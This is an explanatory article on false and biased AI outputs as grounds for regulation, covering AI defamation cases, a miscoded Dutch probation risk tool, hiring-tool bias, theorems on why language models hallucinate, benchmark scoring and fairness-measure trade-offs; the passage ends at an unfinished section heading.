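# False and biased AI outputs as grounds for regulation, and the effect of regulation on innovation

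## What are the harms, and what can a law regulate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, summarise search results, estimate whether offenders will reoffend and sort job applicants. Some of their outputs are false, and some treat groups of people unequally without good reason. Legislatures, courts and regulators have begun to respond with new statutes and existing law on defamation and discrimination. Critics say the new statutes slow down useful products, and some lawmakers have since delayed or repealed their own rules.

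Two kinds of AI system are at issue. Generative models compose text or images, and they power ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Predictive systems return a score, a category or a recommendation, often about a person. The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, covers both with one definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".

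An *error* is any wrong output, such as a false sentence, a miscalculated score or a misclassified job application. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement generated by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Models are prone to hallucination because they produce statistically likely text, which may not be true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, calls this "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also applies the term to answers that contradict the user's prompt or the model's own earlier statements. *Bias* is an unjustified difference in how groups of people are treated or in the results they get. A chatbot's slant towards a party or an ideology is a separate matter, called "political bias" here.

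### Three outputs and the people they hurt

In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google AI Overview had described him as a sex offender. He found out when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. He sued Google and ended the suit in July 2026, according to 105.9 The Region (2026).

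Others have discovered false claims about themselves only by asking a chatbot. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and read that he had murdered his children. Futurism reported that when the German journalist Martin Bernklau wanted to see how his stories were doing online, Microsoft's Copilot presented him as the perpetrator in criminal trials he had covered. People who never ask will not find out unless someone who reads the claims, such as a neighbour or prospective employer, tells them.

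Once the victim has seen the answer, proving that it is false is fairly easy. Someone falsely described as a criminal needs only a saved copy of the answer and a clean criminal record, not statistics or access to the model. The damage is harder to prove, although a cancelled concert comes close to proof.

A wrong risk score is much less visible. The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges using OXREC, a formula from Oxford University that turns thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug use, into a probability of reoffending within two years. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that the service's software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everybody else since the tool came into use in 2018. The software also gave drug problems too little weight. From computer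 simulations, the inspectors estimated that the tool put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high) and about 6% for violent reoffending. The service uses the tool about 44,000 times a year (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services*, 2026).

A suspect whose score is too high may lose some of his liberty, while a score that is too low exposes strangers to a man whom a court might have supervised more closely. Neither the suspect nor the strangers have any reason to check the arithmetic, and nobody checked it for seven years.

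Anyone with the published formula can recalculate one person's score and show that the software got it wrong. Checking whether 35% was the right probability takes a group of people, because one man either reoffends or does not. If the formula gives 100 people a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should reoffend.

When a hiring tool is biased, no one can even identify which applicants it harmed. The vendor pymetrics had job applicants play online games and recommended or rejected them based on the results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the vendor's records of some 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. Among applicants who stated their race, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants overall. That gap is too small to raise concern under the usual American rule of thumb, which is that a group's selection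 rate should be at least four-fifths of the most selected group's. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data to test, the rate for Black applicants fell below that threshold by a statistically significant margin. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone through.

Nobody can identify the 11,513 individually. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, which could come from a fair tool or an unfair one. The harm appears only in the counts, which the vendor and the employers hold. Even the counts do not establish *disparate impact*, the American legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Bommasani and colleagues found a disadvantage, but they had no data on whether the games picked good employees, so whether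 it was justified remains an open question.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and it can be easier to catch. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to HR Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately, reapplied about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. The different responses to the two applications were strong evidence of disparate treatment. The company denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000 (EEOC, 2023).

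### Where a law can take hold

Each of these outputs involved a *developer*, which built the AI system, and a *deployer*, which used it on customers, applicants or citizens. EU law calls the developer the "provider". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six main kinds of actor under the Act, including importers and distributors, but most disputes concern the developer and the deployer.

Suppose the correct OXREC formula puts the risk for a Dutch offender who has not been to prison at 46%, which is in the medium band of 30% to 50%. The software applies the formula for prisoners instead. If the overestimate is of average size, about six percentage points, he scores 52% and his file lists him as high risk.

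The developer of OXREC derived the weight of each answer from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. At this stage, a law can regulate the model by requiring training data that resemble the people the tool will score, tests on such people, and records of both. A check on Dutch offenders showed that OXREC's scores were too high. The developer lowered them for everyone alike, but nobody derived new weights from Dutch data. The deployer may also influence the model. pymetrics trained each of its classifiers on the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role, and the employer influenced the result mainly by choosing those people.

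A law can also regulate the claims that developers and deployers make about a model. OXREC scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands for its ability to tell reoffenders from others, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The inspectors class this ability as "limited". An internal podcast nevertheless told probation officers that their judgement without the tool was no better than flipping a coin. A law against unsupported claims would cover such a statement, or exaggerations in a vendor's brochure, without prescribing how models are built.

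The mistake in this man's score arose later still, when the probation service put the formula into its own software. The published formula was correct, so a law that applied only to the developer would not have covered the swap. Laws on use also place duties on the deployer, such as checking that the software does what the developer intended and that staff know its limits. The AI Act's strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to *high-risk systems*, which are systems put to particular uses such as hiring. The Dutch inspectors think OXREC is one. It is unclear whether such a simple statistical formula counts as AI, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OXREC as its example to explore where the boundary lies.

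A probation officer then reads the score and writes a recommendation, and a judge decides. In American debates about AI, *consequential decisions* are decisions about a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care or a similar good. A law can regulate the decision by requiring reasons, human review or a route of appeal. It can also forbid discriminatory decisions whatever tool was used, as US employment law does. The difference between regulating the tool and regulating the decision matters in practice because a recruiter may correct a skewed hiring tool or make prejudiced decisions despite a sound one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, separates the technical behaviour of a hiring tool from the outcomes of the whole hiring process. Dutch officers may depart from OXREC's result if they give reasons, but the inspectors found that the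 service in some situations encouraged them to adopt it.

The last thing a law can target is the injury, which here is a stricter sentence or condition that the man would have avoided with a correct score. A law can require compensation for that injury without regulating the model. But the man would have to show that the score changed the outcome, and even the inspectors did not examine how much weight officers and courts gave it.

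The chain is shorter for an AI Overview. Google both builds and deploys the system, and whoever reads the summary, such as a concert organiser, makes the consequential choice. A Munich court held in June 2026 that the summaries are Google's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google contests the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

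A law can also regulate the company as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Because the proposal is limited to the most advanced AI, it would do little about simpler tools, such as a thirteen-question formula used in a probation office.

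### Prior rules, liability and disclosure

A *prior rule* is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as testing, documentation or notice. It suits harms that the victims cannot see, because it does not depend on a complaint, but someone must enforce it. European data-protection law already required the Dutch probation service to carry out an impact assessment for each of its four risk tools, and the inspectors found none. Lawmakers must also guess what will go wrong and how soon companies can comply. They may have to revise those guesses, as the European Union did when its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

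*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm after it has occurred. Nobody has to foresee the failure, because the court judges one that has already happened. The prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to take care but lets them choose how. However, somebody must notice the harm, bring a claim and prove it. A musician whose concert was cancelled can do that, but one of several thousand job applicants whom a tool rejected at a slightly higher rate than others probably cannot. This is one reason a public agency such as the EEOC has the power to sue. Older laws may also be poorly suited to AI outputs. German prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint for slander, reasoning that no real person had made the statements.

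*Disclosure* obliges a company or an authority to reveal something to the applicant (that software screened her), to a regulator (how the tests went) or to the public. Most disclosure duties apply before any harm, so in that respect they are prior rules, but they don't require changes to the product and rely on other people to act on the information. Because OXREC's formula was public, inspectors could compare the software with the scientific publication and see that the weight for drug problems was wrong, though publication alone had not led anyone to make the comparison earlier. In hiring, there is often no published information to check the software against. The vendor pymetrics voluntarily gave its data to Bommasani and colleagues, who worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same and ask legislators to consider making researchers' access compulsory.

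### The dispute over early rules

Supporters of regulation argue that AI can harm people who have no say in whether it is used. MacIsaac lost a concert because of an AI Overview, which could have happened even if he had never used one. Job applicants cannot choose an employer's screening software, and suspects cannot choose the probation service's. Nor can they switch vendors, as a dissatisfied customer could. In hiring, the customer is the employer, who may never learn that the software rejected good applicants. When many employers use the same software, an applicant can also get the same result from all of them. Of the people who applied for ten pymetrics positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a June 2025 US Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record, the sponsor of the bill of that name argued that companies can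 find and correct bias in their algorithms "without stifling innovation".

Advocates of restraint doubt that last phrase. They argue that a rule written early is modeled on the products and failures of its day, and can block later products whose benefits nobody has yet seen. The people who would have benefited do not know it, so they file no complaints and appear in no statistics. Advocates of restraint also argue that AI systems should be compared with the alternatives. NIST points out that harm presupposes a baseline, a situation that the AI system makes worse. For most predictive tools, the alternative is a person with errors and prejudices of their own. The Dutch probation service adopted its risk tools partly to guard against its officers' unconscious bias. It told the inspectors that shutting OXREC down would have very damaging operational effects, but later announced a temporary stop.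 On hiring, Bommasani and colleagues cite mixed findings from earlier research. Some studies found that employers who followed an algorithm's recommendations chose better or less conventional applicants, while another found that people who judged with an algorithm's help discriminated more than people who judged alone.

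## Why do generative models state falsehoods, and can the rate be brought to zero?

A lawmaker who wants to compare an AI system with its alternatives, or to cap its errors, needs to know how low the error rate can go. For generative models, part of the answer comes from several papers since 2023 that have proved that certain models must state falsehoods at or above a certain rate. The proofs hold only under particular conditions, and most of their legal implications depend on those conditions.

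Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, a program adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the text in a very large body of writing. The resulting *base model* assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. In *post-training*, the developers change the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and makes fewer errors. The bounds on the error rate mostly apply to base models. Errors persist after post-training for a separate reason, which has more to do with how the industry tests its products.

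### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that predicts text well must hallucinate about some kinds of fact, even if the world never changes and the training text contains no errors.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. The proof does not cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair that is not in its training text.

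Suppose the corpus consists of 1,000 short notices, each stating one person's birthday, and that they are a random sample of all such notices. Famous people appear repeatedly, and most people never appear. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next notice from the same source will state a fact that is absent from the corpus. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good-Turing estimate approximates it as the share of notices whose fact appears exactly once. This works because, if one notice is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the other 999 only if it appeared once. So if 200 of the 1,000 notices state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus, there is about a 20% chance that the next notice will state a new fact.

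The other ingredient is *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to statements. In their version, a model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives any given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could predict better by rescaling them.

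In the source, 20% of notices state birthdays that are not in the corpus. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its probability to statements outside the corpus. Nothing in the corpus indicates which of those statements are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false ones.

In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ M − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

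Here g(H) is the hallucination rate, meaning the share of the model's unprompted output that is false. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, n. Mis measures how far the model is from calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one, so a larger s means that truth is rarer. The hallucination rate is at least M minus miscalibration and two small corrections. With a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and δ set at 1%, the corrections come to about 0.7 percentage points. If M is 20% and miscalibration is 2%, the model hallucinates at least 17% of the time.

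The proof rests on four assumptions, besides random sampling and the absence of prompts:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- The training documents are all true.
- Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.
- Given the training text, no unseen statement is likelier to be true than any other.

Errors in the training text would only add to the model's errors, so the second assumption favours the model. The fourth assumption is restrictive, and Kalai and Vempala call it the most important. If a man eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state what he ate on a Tuesday that no document mentions. They relax the assumption to allow for mild patterns, which weakens the bound.

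The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Book and article titles usually appear many times in a large corpus, so the theorem does not explain the invented references for which chatbots became notorious. Kalai and Vempala suspect that these have other causes, such as limited model capacity. They also write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model somewhat less well calibrated.

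Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that it held. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, and larger language models that learned the data from their prompts. One dataset has 10,000 short biographical records, so they could count every fact and every falsehood. Nobody outside the companies can do this for a commercial model, because the training text is rarely public.

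### Generating a statement and recognising one

Real chatbots receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to cover both. Their central idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training source and half of them falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile. If E is the set of plausible falsehoods, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

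error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

where |V| is the number of valid statements and the error rate is again a share of the model's output.

The sorting can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a tenth of all the falsehoods, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model generates. If it rejects true statements that account for a tenth of the source, a calibrated model gives about a tenth of its output to rejected statements. At most |V| of these are true, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of that tenth is false. The factor of two arises because each kind of mistake affects only half the pile, so an error in a tenth of that half is an error in a twentieth of the whole.

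For birthdays that the training text never mentions, no sorting rule can do better than chance, so the lower bound on errors is high. Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result as a special case. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They also show that a calibrated model could come close to that minimum. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, none of them even in autumn, when his birthday falls.

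Sorting can also fail because the model is poor at the task, in which case the remedy is a better model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, or from questions quite unlike anything in it.

A company may defend a false output as mathematically unavoidable. That defence has some force when the output concerns a rarely mentioned fact, but almost none when the model has miscounted letters. Facts about private individuals are typically rarely mentioned. Einstein's birthday is widely published, while an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, was closer to the ordinary person than to Einstein in this respect.

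### Tests that reward guessing

A model that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It escapes the bound because its output is so unlike the text people write that the miscalibration term in the formula outweighs the other terms. *Abstention*, meaning that a model declines to answer or states that it does not know, is thus the way to avoid the bound, and post-training could in principle teach it.

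Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage abstaining when unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

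"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
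|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula yields 3.) At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% confident in an answer scores best by abstaining. At 0.9, a model that is 80% confident also scores best by abstaining, even though four out of five such answers would have been right. Reducing errors this way always loses some correct answers, and the threshold determines how many are lost for each error avoided.

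The explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but the evidence that benchmark scoring causes false statements is indirect. Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks award points, but did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results.

### A misleading use of the word "innovation"

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a developer cannot eliminate hallucination just by giving up calibration. They call a model innovative if it places any probability on statements outside its training data. This sense of the word is unrelated to new products or economic growth, and their theorem is not evidence that rules against false outputs would hold back either.

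If all the training statements are true, any falsehood must lie outside them, so a model that hallucinates must innovate in this sense. Conversely, a model that innovates gives some probability to at least one statement outside the training data. Under the earlier assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the chance that this statement is true is at most K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements missing from the training data. This chance is tiny, and the model therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

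Nearly all of a model's innovation, meaning its output of statements not in the training corpus, is hallucination. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − K/(δ|U|), where K is the number of truths and |U| is the number of unseen statements. If unseen statements outnumber truths by a million to one and δ is 1%, the multiplier is 0.9999. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula, so collecting more text helps only if the model then produces statements outside the corpus less often.

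How much this implies about current chatbots is less clear. In this framework, a "fact" is anything the source might state, and the assumption about unseen statements does not allow for reasoning. For example, a correct sum that appears in no document is true, but it is also an innovation in Das and Srivastava's sense. Their experiments used n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each new output could pass for a review, and the share that failed tracked the share that was new. They say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models, and suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

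### What a law can ask for

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that no model of any design can be free of hallucination. One of its proofs lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the truth so that the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many of them.

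Neither proof is much use to a lawmaker. The first defines the truth as a function constructed to disagree with each model in turn, so it doesn't show how often a model errs on the questions people ask. The second allows a model to answer only "yes" or "no". A model that can also answer "I don't know" can avoid all errors on the halting problem, though it will leave some questions unanswered.

A ban on all false output is therefore very different from a duty to express uncertainty. A company could be sure of meeting the ban only by limiting its product to questions with checked answers, like the database and calculator above, and in practice that would prohibit general-purpose chatbots. None of the theorems rules out a duty to abstain, or to flag doubt, when the chance of error is high. Kalai and colleagues also describe how an auditor could check compliance without access to the model's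 internal probabilities: ask the same questions under several stated confidence thresholds and see whether errors fall as the threshold rises. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold that the law requires. Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it is likely to do, which differs between uses, and they consider it impractical to set a single penalty on that basis for a general benchmark. Choosing a threshold would be easier for a law aimed at a single use, such as medical advice.

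Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it is summarising, because a developer can compare the summary with the document and discard it if the two do not match. By Ashley MacIsaac's account, the false Google summary about him drew on articles about another man. If so, Google could have checked the summary against those articles, and it cannot use the theorem about rare facts as an excuse.

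But search does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search is inconclusive. Das and Srivastava treat a model and its search tool as one system with a larger store of text, and that system may still generate statements outside the store. Legal research tools that look up case law before answering still make errors.

### What a hallucination rate measures

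A lawmaker who wanted to cap the hallucination rate would have to specify its denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows how much that choice matters. It poses difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports three figures. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is the t = 0.5 rule above. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

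Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the company's previous model. This rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also reported net scores of 43 and 44 at neighbouring settings, which implies that the model answered about 62% of all questions correctly. It was therefore wrong on about 51% of the remaining 38%, or about 19% of all questions. Its accuracy was four points higher than its predecessor's, so the fall in the hallucination rate did not come from abstaining on questions that the older model got right.

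By the start of November, the benchmark had a new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out the questions that had become too easy. A different model led on each of its three measures. The table combines the published figures with approximate shares calculated from them.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
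| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under half | 2–4% | 4% | 46 or lower |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly of the three, but it also gave by far the most wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave almost no wrong answers, but it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Which is better depends on the user. A novelist checking a detail may prefer Claude, while a patient looking up a dose may prefer Gemini.

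A bad product could easily satisfy a cap on the hallucination rate alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of any model on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. A system that declines every question has a rate of zero. A cap on wrong answers as a share of all questions has the same weakness, so a sensible standard would also need to include a measure of usefulness.

The rates are also changing quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were wrong more often than right, and the best net scores were barely above zero. A year later the best score was 54, on a harder set of questions. Scoring practice has also shifted slightly towards what Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the benchmark a weight of 10% in its general model ranking,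 and avoidance of hallucination a further 5%. With those weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate gains from guessing only if its chance of being right is above about 59%, whereas under the usual rule it would gain from guessing with any chance of being right.

AA-Omniscience consists of deliberately hard questions, so its rates do not carry over to everyday use. The best-known study of an everyday use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, with errors such as attributing a claim to an outlet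 that had not made it, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

The 20% figure is the closest to an error rate. The 45% figure also includes answers that were accurate but badly sourced or short of context, though it is often quoted as if all of those answers were false. Both figures describe the assistants of mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the underlying models. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether people who asked an assistant about the news were worse informed than they would otherwise have been.

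## How is bias measured, and does correcting it cost accuracy?

Bias usually shows only when a tool's results are compared between groups, whereas a factual error, such as a wrong birthday, can be checked in a single answer. There are several reasonable ways to compare groups, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. The choice of measure also affects the political argument over whether correcting bias makes AI less accurate. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump asserted that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", since repealed and replaced, "may even force AI models to produce false results". Some corrections for bias do reduce a tool's accuracy, but others improve it.

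### Treatment, impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. An investigator can test for disparate treatment by changing only a protected trait, as the iTutorGroup applicant did by reapplying with a later date of birth. Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the usual sequence in court. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity, and the employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

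The four-fifths rule provides a first check for bias. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose that 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for a job, and that 50 of the Group A applicants and 20 of the Group B applicants are qualified. A screening tool selects 50 people from Group A and 20 from Group B. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.4, so the tool fails badly on this measure.

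Yet a tool that selected every qualified person and nobody else would also pick 50 and 20 and fail the rule by the same margin, while a lottery would be expected to pass. The rule also doesn't adjust for sample size. If the tool selected five of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from the other, the ratio would still be 0.4, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

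If a tool fails the rule, the next question is therefore whether the employer can justify it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, phrases this question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

The Trump administration wants to make that question much easier for employers to answer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. Knappenberger reports that, in the office's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. A plaintiff would have to identify an alternative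 that served the employer equally well. Under that reading, the vendor of the tool in the example would face little legal risk.

The opinion followed an April 2025 order to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", after which the Justice Department repealed its own regulations on the subject, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). The EEOC put the Uniform Guidelines on a list of rules it intends to rescind, though the law firm Ogletree (2026) notes that such a list does not change the law. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still sue no matter what the agencies do.

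### Why the measures conflict

The selection ratio ignores whether the tool picked the right people. Other measures compare its mistakes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants, of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Selected but unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| Share of the qualified whom the tool selects | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
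| Share of the unqualified whom the tool selects | 20% | 5% |

An employer could call this tool fair because recommended applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. A qualified applicant could agree, since she has an 80% chance of being recommended in either group. But an unqualified applicant from Group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from Group B.

A mistaken selection in hiring benefits the applicant, but a mistaken high-risk rating in criminal justice can deprive a defendant of liberty, and there the same conflict caused a public dispute. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined the scores that a commercial tool called COMPAS gave to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.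 The vendor replied, also correctly, that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since about six in ten of the people who received it did reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why such disputes arise. Let p be a group's *base rate*, here the share of its applicants who are qualified. Let s be the share of the qualified whom the tool selects, and v the share of the selected who are qualified. Then

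share of the unqualified whom the tool selects = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

The formula comes from counting applicants. Out of 100 applicants, the tool selects 100 × p × s qualified people. It also selects 1 − v unqualified people for every v qualified ones, so multiplying by (1 − v)/v gives the number of wrong selections. Dividing that number by the 100 × (1 − p) unqualified applicants gives the share of them the tool selects. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for Group B.

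If s and v are the same for both groups, only p can differ. So whenever the base rates differ, the rates of wrong selection must differ too, however well the tool is designed, unless it never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three properties that a fair score might have. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that about 80% of the people who score 80% are qualified. The average score of qualified people should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of unqualified people.

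Suppose a score has all three properties. Call the average score of the qualified x and that of the unqualified y. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranged, that is

p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

Because Group A's base rate is 50%, 1 − x must equal y, and because Group B's is 20%, 1 − x must also equal 4y. Both can hold only if y is 0 and x is 1, which means the tool identifies with certainty who is qualified.

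The screening tool can illustrate this if its scores are calibrated. Everyone it selects scores 80%. Of the 50 people it rejects from Group A, ten are qualified, so all 50 score 20%. Of the 80 it rejects from Group B, four are qualified, so all 80 score 5%. Qualified people then have similar average scores, 68% in Group A and 65% in Group B, but unqualified people average 32% in Group A and about 9% in Group B.

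A law that required equality on every measure would therefore be impossible to meet wherever base rates differ. A legislature has to choose a measure, and the sensible choice depends on which mistake does the most harm. The employer in the example could equalise the rates of wrong selection by accepting about a dozen more unqualified people from Group B, but this would help only those dozen. A court that detains people based on a score has much more reason to care about wrongly rating people as high-risk.

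### What experiments on language models have found

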